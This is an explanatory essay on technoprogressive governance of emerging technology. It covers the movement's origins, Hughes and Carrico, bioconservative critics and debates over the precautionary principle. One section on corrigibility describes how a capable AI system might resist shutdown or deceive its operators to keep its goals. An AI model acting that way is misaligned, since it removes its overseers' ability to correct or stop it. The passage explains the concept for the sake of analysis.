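# Technoprogressive governance of advanced technology: its origins, its commitments and its rivals

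## What "technoprogressive" means

Technoprogressivism is a political position on the governance of powerful technologies. Its adherents hold that technological change counts as progress only when democratic institutions make it safe and share its benefits fairly. They apply this mainly to emerging technologies (those still taking shape that could have very large effects), such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI), genetic engineering and anti-aging medicine. The position grew out of the left wing of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. Its main organisation, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is a small American think tank founded in 2004. Supporters issued a declaration in 2014, and in 2026 one of them, David Wood, published a list of commitments for governing AI, biotechnology and other emerging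 technologies.

Technoprogressives have defined themselves in two ways. The IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology* claims that innovations can free people when they are "democratically and transparently regulated for safety and efficacy" and then available to everyone on fair terms. This wording dates back at least to the IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014). *What is a Technoprogressive?* (Treder, 2009) gives an older and stricter definition, which Treder took from Wikipedia and said the IEET was mostly satisfied with. Under this definition, new knowledge and powers are not proper progress "unless and until" they come with a just distribution of costs, risks and benefits. Likewise, more democracy and less violence are good but inadequate without the science and technology to support them. The rhetorician Dale Carrico similarly insisted in *Technoprogressivism beyond technophilia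 and technophobia* that anyone who talks about progress keep both its technical and its political side in view.

Evidence can count against the IEET's version, which is about cause and effect, but it has little bearing on the stricter version, which is about which changes should be called "progress". The two can lead to different judgments in ordinary cases. If a dictatorship vaccinates its population, the vaccinated live longer whether or not anyone voted on it. A technoprogressive can call that a real benefit and still deny that it is progress in the full sense, because a ruler who chooses to provide medicine can also choose to withdraw it. But the bluntest form of the claim, that technology frees people *only* under democratic control, is hard to defend as a historical claim.

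### A small movement

Very few people call themselves technoprogressives. The IEET took in $103,496 in 2025 and spent $198,352, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Institute For Ethics And Emerging Technologies Inc*. Its executive director, the sociologist James Hughes, draws no salary.

The French association Technoprog has been on the national register since February 2010, according to Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025). Its president, Marc Roux, reported in a January 2017 talk, *Entre le désir d’améliorer l’homme et la peur de le perdre*, that membership had risen over three or four years from just over ten people to more than a hundred, with about a thousand sympathisers. Its public work is still modest. AFT Technoprog's *Débat citoyen* (2026), for example, announces a discussion of health and technology at a restaurant in Strasbourg.

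London Futurists is a discussion group open to anybody, with no doctrine to sign. It looks much bigger than the other two organisations because the events site Meetup lists it with 9,827 members, more than any other group in the site's transhumanism category. But two of its events one April had 21 and 32 people down to attend. Wood, who organises it, is also the IEET's treasurer, and IRCAM's biographical note *Marc Roux* lists Roux as an IEET research fellow, so the three organisations are closer to one circle of people than to three separate groups. The listing for London Futurists' *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, a free two-day conference held with the IEET in September 2026, recorded 160 attendees.

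One reason to study technoprogressives is that some of their policies now have much larger sponsors. In its May newsletter, the IEET (2026) applied the label "technoprogressive" to proposals by Ro Khanna, a California congressman, and Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, including universal basic income, progressive taxes and sovereign wealth funds. The label is the IEET's own, and it offered no evidence that either politician had taken the ideas from its circle. Technoprogressives have also attracted some academic interest. *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income* (Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda Etxebarria, 2024) is an interview with Hughes for a philosophy journal.

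The better reason to study technoprogressives is that they expect technology to transform human life and also want strong political control over it. People who expect the transformation often want politics to stay out of the way, and people who want strong control often doubt the transformation will happen. If these views conflict, it would be useful to know where, and Wood has written down his commitments in enough detail for others to check them.

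### The two premises

The position starts from two claims: technology changes what is possible, and institutions determine who gains from the change and who is harmed. Wood published a version of them on his blog, dw2, in July 2026, in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, and revised it that September in *The vital foundation*. He reads them as the two halves of the word "technoprogressive". Each claim excludes a view that many sensible people hold.

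The claim about technology excludes what Wood calls technological complacency, the view that talk of radical technology is irresponsible hype or, more mildly, that discussions of human welfare should stick to existing technology. Wood grants that much of this talk is inflated. But he argues that while some technologies merely improve an existing activity, others change what a whole society can do, and that the later, indirect effects can outweigh the first applications. Early steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines, and an observer who judged them by that use alone would not have foreseen the railways.

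The premise has fairly modest implications. Exaggeration in some forecasts is no reason to ignore all of them, and a society that waits until a technology is mature before considering rules may find that the technology has already changed who has the power to make them. But the premise does not help distinguish sound forecasts from inflated ones. The IEET's claim that "this time is different" and that new technology will sharply reduce the demand for human labour needs its own evidence.

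The claim about institutions excludes technological solutionism, the belief that technology solves social problems by itself. Techno-optimism is a closely related view. MIT's *Key definitions* describe it as the philosophy that new technology will inevitably improve lives, so that delay is wasteful even if early versions hurt some people. Technoprogressives respond by pointing to how the gains are distributed. Roux argues that in a very unequal society any new technology is likely to entrench the inequality first, and that the powerful have always had the first use of new tools. Wood argues that courts, markets and scientific norms let strangers cooperate while limiting fraud, and that more depends on these institutions as technology makes both cooperation and fraud bigger and faster. In an essay for the IEET, Carrico criticized policy advice presented as neutral, arguing that it takes the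 existing distribution of power as its starting point and so implicitly endorses it.

The same drug, one that adds ten healthy years to life, would produce different societies depending on whether a public health service bought it for everyone or a patent holder priced it for the rich.

Technoprogressive governance can mean less regulation as well as more, because institutions can also do harm by preventing useful things. In the IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, Hughes blames regulation for the failure of California's high-speed rail plans and for scarce housing in Democratic states. In the same piece, he wants strong public governance of AI and lighter clinical rules for longevity therapies.

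The two premises also establish less than they appear to. They rule out two views, but a libertarian could accept both premises and conclude that private property and free markets are the institutions that matter. Technoprogressives make a further judgement about values, that democratic bodies should set the terms and that a technology's gains should reach everyone. Wood's second premise, that society matters a great deal, is not enough to support that judgement.

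### Four questions for any philosophy of technology governance

What counts as progress? Who decides? Who bears the burden of proof? What should be done about harm that cannot be undone?

Anyone who governs a technology answers these questions, even by setting no rules. In a country with no rules on new chemicals, manufacturers decide what goes on sale, sales are the measure of success, anyone who objects has to prove harm, and the country lives with any harm that turns out to be permanent.

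The question about progress comes before the others because its answer determines which facts are relevant. If progress means greater capability, a faster chip is progress. But if it means longer and freer lives for everyone, someone has to find out who benefited from the chip and how before calling it progress.

Technoprogressives want accountable public authorities to regulate technology, but they also hold, as the IEET puts it, that sane adults "have a right to control their own bodies and minds". These commitments are compatible when a choice affects only the person making it, but less so for genetic choices about children, which the IEET also supports, because the person who decides is not the one who lives with the result. A heritable change would also affect descendants, who cannot be consulted.

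A regulator can make two kinds of mistake, allowing something harmful or blocking something useful. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for emerging technologies, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. Technoprogressives disagree about this. Roux accepts a precautionary principle "reasonably applied" and wants far more risk testing before products reach the market than is now usual. Hughes wants the rules for enhancement and longevity therapies streamlined. A system might combine more tests with faster decisions, but the two demands conflict, at least until someone designs such a system.

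Irreversible harm needs separate treatment because its duration can greatly increase the expected loss. Suppose a new organism has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing damage worth 10 units a year. If the authorities can notice the damage and recall the organism after five years, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5 units. If the organism breeds in the wild and the damage lasts five hundred years, the expected loss is 50 units (counting future years equally). A delay that revealed the danger in time but caused a loss of 5 units would not be worthwhile in the first case, but would be well worthwhile in the second. The same reasoning can also count against delay. People who die while a safe therapy waits for approval are an irreversible loss too, and Wood includes the harm from inaction among the things a cautious decision-maker must consider.

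### Neighbours and rivals

Four other positions come up often in this debate. They do not all answer the same question, so people can combine them in ways that look odd at first.

Transhumanists want science and technology to improve human bodies and minds, and they regard aging, disease and involuntary death as, in Treder's words, "unnecessary and undesirable". This view concerns what counts as progress but leaves open who should decide, so there are libertarian transhumanists as well as technoprogressive ones. Roux describes technoprogressivism as a transhumanism of the left. Wood now prefers to keep the two terms separate because, after twenty years of defending transhumanists against charges of selfishness and quackery, he is close to conceding that the reputation of the word "transhumanism" can't be saved.

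Bioconservatives oppose technologies that would alter human nature. Their grounds may be religious, ecological or egalitarian, but Carrico, an opponent, says they are united by their use of "the natural" as a moral category. The IEET's *The Third Axis* replies that the real issues are safety and equality, followed closely by bodily autonomy.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about the burden of proof. Under milder versions, a lack of proof that something is harmful does not justify withholding protection against it. Strong versions require the developer to prove safety first. A transhumanist can accept the principle in some form, as Roux does.

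Accelerationists, in the sense used here, want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible with few political limits. The best-known form of this view is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Accelerationists and technoprogressives both believe that very powerful technology is coming, but they disagree about nearly everything that should be done about it. Hughes dismisses "laissez-faire accelerationism" as a fashion and calls for strong governance of AI.

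### Two meanings of "corrigibility"

Corrigibility, the capacity to be corrected, has a broad meaning in technoprogressive writing and a narrow one in AI research.

Wood uses "corrigible" in a broad sense. A belief, institution or technology is corrigible if people can find and correct its errors, using evidence for beliefs, experience for institutions and observed consequences for technologies. He applies this test to his own principles too. Elections, appeal courts, product recalls and journals' retraction policies are all means of correction in this sense.

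In AI research, a corrigible system lets its operators change its goals, retrain it or switch it off, and does not resist or deceive them when they try. Researchers do not expect intelligence alone to make a system corrigible. For almost any goal, a system will usually make more progress if it stays switched on and keeps that goal, so a capable system may have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

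Either kind of corrigibility can exist without the other. A legislature that revises its laws promptly might still license an AI system that resists shutdown, and then be unable to stop it after changing its mind. Or an AI system might obey its owner perfectly while the owner answers to no one. The July commitments cover both cases under one item, by which high-stakes systems should stay subject to correction, constraint and finally loss of authority through accountable human institutions. The word "accountable" matters because if a ruler whom nobody can remove is able to switch off every AI system in the country, the systems are corrigible in the AI researcher's sense but the government is not corrigible in Wood's.

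## Origins, 1998 to 2008

Technoprogressives began as a minority in the transhumanist movement, which mostly opposed government interference. In the 1990s the best organised transhumanists were the Extropians, a largely American group led by the British-born philosopher Max More. More and a fellow graduate student, T.O. Morrow, launched the journal *Extropy* in 1988, then an email list and an institute. The Extropians' early principles included "spontaneous order", a belief drawn from Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand that free markets coordinate people well and that states stifle them.

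*The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) reported polls of Extropians from February and March of that year. Of those who answered, 56% described themselves as libertarians or anarchists, more than 80% were male and more than half were under 30. Some leading members had little interest in what would happen to everyone else. When the critic Mark Dery asked about the social effects of advanced robots, the roboticist Hans Moravec, an Extropian board member, replied that these effects hardly mattered, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

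More moderated his own views. Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) replaced spontaneous order with "open society", which made room for the rule of law and for many kinds of government, though not theocracy or dictatorship. He was still wary of "coercive political solutions".

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in 1998 as a home for a wider range of political views. (Hughes dates its founding to 1997.) In their declaration, first drafted by 1999, the founders and their collaborators worried about unnecessary bans on technology, as the Extropians did, but also that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could wipe out intelligent life. They wanted "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". In an accompanying list of questions and answers, they conceded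 that the rich might get intelligence-boosting technology first, and suggested that a society that objected could tax and redistribute, or cover genetic enhancement under social security. They left each society to decide whether it objected, and endorsed no party or programme.

This neutrality was tested in 2000, when Hughes revealed that one site in a ring of linked transhumanist websites was full of neo-Nazi propaganda and called for state-enforced eugenics. Members of the ring disagreed about whether to expel it, and the owner shut down the whole ring instead. The WTA voted in early 2002 that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism. Hughes thought the underlying problem was that people could combine the core transhumanist ideas with almost any secular ideology, including fascism. If so, transhumanists who cared about democracy needed to argue for it separately.

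### Hughes's case for democratic transhumanism

Hughes had once edited the zine *EcoSocialist Review*, according to Utne's 2005 magazine feature *Humanity*. He taught health policy at a Connecticut college and was the WTA's executive director. He set out his argument in the essay *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) and expanded it into the book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He was trying to persuade both left-wingers who disliked biotechnology and transhumanists who disliked the state, two groups that distrusted each other.

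Hughes told the left that it was abandoning its own tradition. Condorcet and William Godwin had hoped in the 1790s that reason would defeat death as well as tyranny, and in 1923 the Marxist biologist J.B.S. Haldane predicted artificial wombs. Hughes blamed Nazi eugenics, the atomic bomb and environmental damage for turning later progressives against technology. His main argument was that a technology does not determine who controls it, and that anyone who rejects biotechnology because capitalists developed it would also have to reject nearly every other modern technology.

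Hughes's first argument to libertarians was about catastrophe. Most transhumanists accepted that engineered organisms, nanotechnology or AI could do enormous damage, and Hughes pointed out that no insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. The economics support him, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion sells a product that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is $100,000, a thousandth of the total. Lawsuits after the event will not give it enough reason to be careful, so somebody has to set rules beforehand. By Hughes's account, even Max More, who later wrote the proactionary principle in defence of innovation, had come to accept some preventive government action.

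That argument justifies only safety rules for catastrophic technologies, so Hughes needed other arguments for the welfare state. He wanted national health insurance to cover enhancement because, if only the wealthy could buy genetic improvements, their children would be healthier, cleverer and longer-lived than everyone else's. He also expected automation to destroy jobs, so he proposed a guaranteed income. The book ends with a programme that includes health care and a basic income for all, and reform of gene patents.

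This was partly an appeal to fairness and partly tactical. Hughes warned libertarians that a frightened public would ban enhancement unless governments made it safe and shared it out. The warning works only while the public is frightened, and a libertarian could respond by trying to change public opinion. Hughes admitted that he had no conclusive argument. He thought that comparing actual welfare states with ideal markets, or the reverse, settled little, and that political convictions were "largely a matter of faith". The promise of universal access also narrowed. In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) proposed that a basic health plan include only some enhancements, which means that someone has to decide which ones.

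He also argued that rights should depend on being a person rather than on being human. In *Humanism for personhood*, Hughes (2004) argued that human life is valuable because of "thought, feeling, and conscience", and that the struggles against slavery and for women's suffrage had already established that biological categories, such as species, are a bad basis for rights. On this view, great apes, genetically altered people and machines with minds could all be citizens, while an embryo, which has human DNA but no thoughts, could not.

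Newborn babies are the obvious difficulty for Hughes's view that rights depend on capacities. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005) argued that if personhood requires self-awareness, then infants and people with profound cognitive disabilities lose every right except perhaps a right not to suffer needlessly. The review is polemical, and the claim about infants is the reviewer's inference, but the objection is serious. A threshold low enough to protect babies, such as the capacity to feel, also covers a great many animals, while a high one excludes some humans whom almost everybody wants to protect. Hughes could base babies' rights on what they will become or on their place in a family, but then capacities would no longer be the only thing that mattered, and opponents of abortion could use the same reasoning about embryos.

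Finally, Hughes proposed splitting the left-right political spectrum into an economic axis and a cultural one, and adding a biopolitical axis that ran from bioconservatives to transhumanists. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, traces the idea to the futurist FM-2030, who in 1973 proposed an "up-wing" politics that would replace left and right. Hughes kept left and right because he thought transhumanists would still disagree about taxes and public services.

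Hughes's evidence was that old enemies had begun to cooperate. In 2002 the activist Jeremy Rifkin, formerly a socialist, gathered more than a hundred signatures from bioethicists and progressives for a petition that in effect backed a Republican bill to criminalise research on cloned embryos. But Hughes also reported that many signatories, when contacted, had not realised they were supporting criminal penalties, so the petition is weak evidence of a real alliance.

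The libertarian journalist Ronald Bailey reviewed the book for Reason in 2005, in *Trans-Human Expressway*. He agreed that the main divide of the century would be between transhumanists and bioconservatives, but he rejected the book's politics, called the book "wrongheaded" and predicted that libertarians would win.

### Carrico and the word "technoprogressive"

Hughes co-founded the IEET in 2004, while still running the WTA. Dale Carrico, one of the IEET's first fellows, was then finishing a doctorate in rhetoric at Berkeley. He popularised the word "technoprogressive".

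One account, probably mistaken, dates "technoprogressive" to Extropian jargon of 1999, in which it supposedly meant removing all political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on self-realisation. Max More used nearly the same phrase in *The Extropian Principles*, but to define "perpetual progress". If some Extropian did use "technoprogressive" in that sense, its political meaning has since almost reversed, from removing political limits to insisting on democratic ones.

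The documented history of the word "technoprogressive" begins later. Carrico's essay *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, from December 2004, still used "tech-progressive". A few weeks later Hughes interviewed him for a broadcast titled *Technoprogressives* (2005). Carrico wanted the word to replace "transhumanist", which he considered a poor category. But Hughes and others at the IEET adopted it, and many left-wing transhumanists came to call themselves technoprogressives. By 2009 Hughes was treating the word as overlapping with his own "democratic transhumanism".

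Carrico gave his fullest statement in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*. He complained that English has words for people who uncritically love or dread technology, but no common word for someone who looks closely at both its promise and its dangers. He thought both groups made the same mistake of treating "technology" as a single thing to be for or against. He argued that people should instead judge particular outcomes by asking who gains from a development, who pays for it, who runs the risks, and whether they agreed to it. This is the reasoning behind his rule that technical advance without fairer distribution is not progress.

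Carrico supported the rule with a historical claim he called a truism, that humanity has had the technical means to end poverty and illiteracy since the eighteenth century and only politics has prevented it. The claim is implausible for poverty, because output per person was then so low that dividing it equally would have left nearly everyone poor. This supports the other half of his position, that fairness also needs technology.

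Carrico's policies were close to Hughes's: a basic income, universal health care and a democratic world government. But he put more weight on consent. Someone who joins a risky drug trial because they cannot pay the rent has signed the form, but Carrico would call that consent "vacuous". A basic income and free health care make consent real by giving people the means to refuse. He also wanted the right to modify one's body to include an equal right to leave it alone. A deaf person who values being deaf has no defect for society to correct, and Carrico thought that calling a change an "enhancement" often disguised somebody's preference as a fact. Hughes, by contrast, had looked forward to parents guaranteeing their children biological capacities equal to other children's. Carrico's view leaves much less room for a public standard of what those capacities should be.

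Carrico disagreed with the new political axis too. By Hughes's own standard, an axis is useful when a person's position on one issue predicts their position on others. Carrico argued that you cannot confidently predict what someone thinks about mass automation or artificial intelligence from their views on cloning or embryo screening. Surveys of public attitudes could settle this, but Hughes argued mainly from the behaviour of activists, who are more likely than the public to hold a consistent set of views. Carrico also thought it insulting to call opponents of such technologies "luddites", as Hughes regularly did, since most of them rely on modern medicine and are grateful for it.

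### Why Carrico broke with the futurists

Carrico remained an IEET fellow until 2008, the year the WTA renamed itself Humanity+, as Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* records. He had never called himself a transhumanist, so he had nothing to renounce, but he changed his estimate of how much harm organised futurists were doing.

He criticized what he called "superlative" talk, in which some imagined technology is so powerful that it ends death, scarcity or human history as we know it. In a summary reprinted in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he argued that such talk distorts public decisions about technology. It feeds panic and greed, reduces complicated developments to simple stories of apocalypse or transcendence, and draws attention away from questions such as who can get a hospital bed. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico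 (2013) later distinguished progress, which people struggle for in pursuit of openly stated political ends, from destiny, which is supposed to arrive regardless.

*Does transhumanism matter?* explains Carrico's critique as a claim about continuity: transhumanists exaggerate errors that politicians, companies and journalists also make when they talk about technology. If he was right, the size of the movement did not matter. The "TESCREAL" critics of Silicon Valley later made related charges. Carrico took to calling transhumanists "Robot Cultists". A blogger at The New Atlantis, a conservative journal critical of transhumanism, agreed with much of what he said but thought the phrase made him sound as insular as the transhumanists.

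Hughes answered in 2009 by comparing the quarrel to old left-wing disputes over "bourgeois deviationism" and calling Carrico a purist. He argued that left-wing transhumanists could ally with libertarians on some issues and with left-wing bioconservatives on others, and that refusing all such alliances would waste opportunities. He added that progressives outnumbered libertarians two to one among self-identified transhumanists in a survey he had published in 2005. The survey is evidence against the idea that transhumanism is inherently libertarian, but it does not address Carrico's complaint about what futurist talk does to public debate, because left-wing futurists can exaggerate as easily as libertarian ones.

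Some dramatic predictions deserve attention because they come true, at least in part. Carrico listed strong artificial intelligence, mind uploading, molecular manufacturing and rejuvenation medicine among the idealised technologies that captivated market-minded futurists. Two decades later, AI is a pressing concern for governments, while mind uploading is still speculation. Ignoring the whole list would have been a mistake because of AI, but taking every item seriously would have wasted a good deal of effort.

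### The bioconservative case

Transhumanists and technoprogressives both defined themselves against the bioconservatives, whose best-known writers were the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the physician and ethicist Leon Kass and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Kass chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council and Fukuyama sat on it, so in the early 2000s the two had far more access to power than any transhumanist. Hughes often treated the bioconservatives as reactionaries. A reviewer for The New Atlantis noted that *Citizen Cyborg* at least acknowledged its opponents' arguments but seldom took them very seriously. All three writers had stronger arguments than the label "bio-Luddite" suggests.

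In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argued that human enhancement could undermine political equality. People differ greatly in talent and strength, but liberal democracies treat them as equals because they share a human nature. If some people acquired a different nature, with much greater abilities, this justification would no longer hold. The enhanced might come to believe they were entitled to rule, and they might be able to do so.

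Hughes replied that rights have a different basis, personhood, which gives enhanced and unenhanced people the same claim to them. He expected public funding to keep the gap between the two groups small. He also thought the first posthumans would be in danger, as a small minority among people who feared them, and he wanted a strong democratic state to protect them. This is a good answer to the question of who ought to have rights, but Fukuyama was also asking whether the powerful would go on respecting the rights of the weak, and a better theory of rights cannot guarantee that. The reply therefore depends on universal access working in practice, and early enough that an enhanced elite could not block it.

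Kass defended the given limits of human life. He argued that mortality makes our choices serious, that an achievement owed to a drug is less fully one's own, and that widespread revulsion at something like cloning may express a wisdom that people cannot easily put into words. Carrico answered that nobody owns the meaning of being human, and that people have always worked it out together, partly through their tools. He rejected praise for the "deeper meaning" of suffering that medicine could relieve. Revulsion is also a poor guide on its own, since many people once felt it towards interracial marriage. But a technoprogressive can refuse to base laws on Kass's view and still grant that he may be right about what makes a life go well. Carrico also insisted on the right to decline enhancement, which would matter a great deal to anyone who agreed with Kass.

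Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) gives the general transhumanist response, which is to welcome the technology, defend human rights and individual choice, and act against specific threats such as bioweapons. In 2009, Hughes concluded that regulation and universal health care could satisfy critics who worried about safety and fairness, but that a common political programme was unlikely with those who revered human uniqueness for its own sake.

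Habermas fits neither side of that division, because his objection in *The Future of Human Nature* to parents choosing their children's traits rested on autonomy, a value that technoprogressives share. He reasoned that children can challenge and eventually reject their upbringing but cannot do the same with a genome that their parents selected for their own purposes, so they may not be able to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives or as their parents' equals.

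Habermas's point still holds against the usual reply, which is that no child consents to its genes and that chance is no kinder than a loving parent. A designed child lives with another person's intentions, whereas nobody intends anything by chance. The point is especially awkward for Carrico, whose politics rested on informed and unpressured consent, which an embryo cannot give. Technoprogressives could restrict parents to changes that almost any child would later welcome, such as resistance to a serious disease, which is close to the limit Habermas himself set.

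## The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle applies to technologies whose safety is still in doubt, whereas bioconservatives could object to a technology even if everyone agreed it was safe. Most arguments against the principle work only against some versions of it.

The best-known mild version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This changes little besides the standard of evidence. A government can no longer refuse to act because the science is unfinished, but it can still refuse because the threat is minor, the remedy is too expensive or the country is too poor, since states apply the approach only "according to their capabilities". The principle places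 no new burden of proof on anyone, and an activity can still continue by default until a government decides otherwise.

Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on the strong version in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their text appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which helped convene the meeting. Under this text, precautionary measures "should be taken" against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, even if some causes and effects are unproven. An uncertain threat thus becomes a reason to act, which goes further than the Rio version's rejection of uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. The participants also moved the burden of proof from the public to "the proponent of an activity". SEHN took this to mean that those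 responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness.

The participants did not specify what should happen by default. A precautionary measure could be a warning label, but if a developer has to prove safety, the natural reading is that the activity cannot begin until the developer does so. Critics seldom mention that the participants also asked for an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

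Suppose laboratory tests show that a new pesticide harms fish at high doses, but nobody has studied its effects in rivers. Without a precautionary rule, the maker can sell it, and a fishery that loses its stock has to prove the cause. Under the Rio version, the regulator cannot use the missing river study as a reason to delay a cheap measure, such as requiring an unsprayed strip along the banks. Under the Wingspread version, the maker has to do the river study and probably cannot sell the pesticide until it is finished.

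### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European policy on genetically modified (GM) crops is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, and it has lasted long enough for people to judge the results. According to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), many Europeans reasoned that strict rules were justified because the effects were uncertain and real harm was possible. Many Americans replied that the likely benefits far outweighed the likely harms.

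European Union law requires a developer to submit a risk assessment before releasing a GM crop. From late 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops because several member states blocked them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay was undue and that some national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The WTO did not rule on whether the crops were safe. European farmers have grown only one GM crop on any significant scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

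In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to human health than conventional foods. As part of the review, they compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of it because of Europe's caution. They found no pattern suggesting that GM food had caused disease.

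The restrictions had drawbacks. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and reduced pesticide use by 37% on average, though yields rose more in developing countries than in rich ones. In 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina.

On food safety, Europe's rules seem to have prevented little or no harm, and they had real drawbacks. The original pause was not foolish, because regulators in 1998 did not have the findings of the 2016 review. Keeping the restrictions after the evidence had come in is much harder to defend. The environmental worries were better founded than the medical ones, because American weeds evolved resistance to the herbicide that farmers use with many GM crops.

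One case cannot show whether precaution usually does more good than harm, and other cases support it. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, researchers examined 88 supposed false alarms and concluded that only four had led to needless regulation. The agency is sympathetic to precaution, and the researchers set many of the 88 aside because the science was still unsettled, so four is probably an underestimate. Even so, the finding suggests that critics have been too quick to call warnings false.

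### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option, including inaction, carries some risk. If a regulator may not take any step that might cause harm, it may neither approve a new drug, which could have side effects, nor withhold it, because patients could die without it. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks, especially new or unnatural ones, and overlook the rest.

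A strict rule against uncertain harm would have forbidden Germany both from running its nuclear reactors and from closing them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government closed eight reactors almost at once and scheduled the rest for closure. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the replacement power, much of it from coal, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution.

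A defender of the Wingspread statement could reply that it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an "activity", and that withholding a drug is not an activity. This makes the rule consistent, but only by ignoring the harm people fail to prevent, even though dying for lack of a drug is as great a harm as being killed by one. The objection applies less to the Rio version because it forbids nothing, but for the same reason it rarely settles a dispute.

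Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, preferred to balance costs against benefits. This works well when someone can estimate the probabilities. For an untried technology, the estimates may be little better than guesses, and defenders of precaution have focused on such cases.

### Limiting the rule to catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that precaution should mean maximin, the choice of the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under certain conditions. He took three of them from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that absurd fears cannot trigger the rule. Steigleder,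 Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call his paper seminal and report growing support for precautionary principles of this kind.

A made-up example shows how the conditions work. Suppose a country can permit a chemical that will either produce a gain of 3 units or cause a disaster worth −1,000, or ban it for a value of 0. Permitting it has a positive expected value only if the probability of disaster is below about 0.3%. If experts cannot say whether that probability is 0.01% or 5%, they cannot tell which option has the higher expected value, and giving up 3 units to rule out the disaster seems sensible. But if the possible gain is 5,000 units, permitting the chemical has the higher expected value unless the probability of disaster exceeds about 83%. Maximin would still recommend the ban, which is why Gardiner needs the condition about gains.

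A rule that compares worst outcomes usually favours one option, which answers the charge of paralysis. But the rule seldom applies, because its conditions aren't met when inaction might also end in catastrophe. Much also depends on what counts as "realistic", and philosophers have not agreed on a threshold.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. The first is that decision-makers who lack precise probabilities should assume unfavourable ones. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Better evidence about the probabilities undermines the first reason for caution, but someone who accepts the second will stay cautious.

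Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors offered a different defence of the principle in 2014, based on ruin, which they defined as global, irreversible harm. If each new venture carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten thousand, a society has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 ventures and less than a 1% chance of surviving 50,000. Benefits are useless to a society that no longer exists, so they thought cost-benefit analysis was the wrong tool for such risks. They wanted governments to manage most dangers in the ordinary way, including nuclear power, whose accidents they regarded as local. But they opposed GM crops, which they thought could do damage that spread through the whole living world.

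The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk never falls. If the first venture carries a 1% risk of ruin and people learn enough to halve the risk each time, the chance of surviving an unlimited number of ventures is about 98%. Treating ruin as an infinite loss is also open to Sunstein's objection, because a society that forgoes new technology might be ruined by an asteroid or a plague that the technology could have stopped. And the formula cannot show that GM crops carry a risk of ruin that ordinary plant breeding does not, which was the point in dispute.

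Stirling (2016) defends precaution as a way to give the public more democratic choice over the direction of innovation. Instead of only approving or rejecting a GM crop on safety grounds, a regulator can ask how best to control a pest and compare the crop with pesticides, crop rotation and conventional breeding. The best of the four need not be free of risk. This approach fits the Wingspread participants' demand to examine the full range of alternatives. It also makes precaution harder to distinguish from the broad comparison of costs and benefits that Sunstein wanted, though Stirling's approach involves more people.

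### The proactionary principle

Max More thought that all versions of the precautionary principle obstructed progress, and wrote a replacement after the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit of 2004. More's first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* had seven clauses. By November of the following year More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, had ten:

1. Guard the freedom to innovate. Anyone who proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
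2. Use objective methods. Decision-makers should publish their forecasting procedures, choose disinterested experts, appoint a devil's advocate and submit to audits.
3. Be comprehensive. They should consider every reasonable option, including no action, and count indirect effects and the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology.
4. Be open to everyone whom the decision might affect.
5. Keep the methods as simple as the problem allows.
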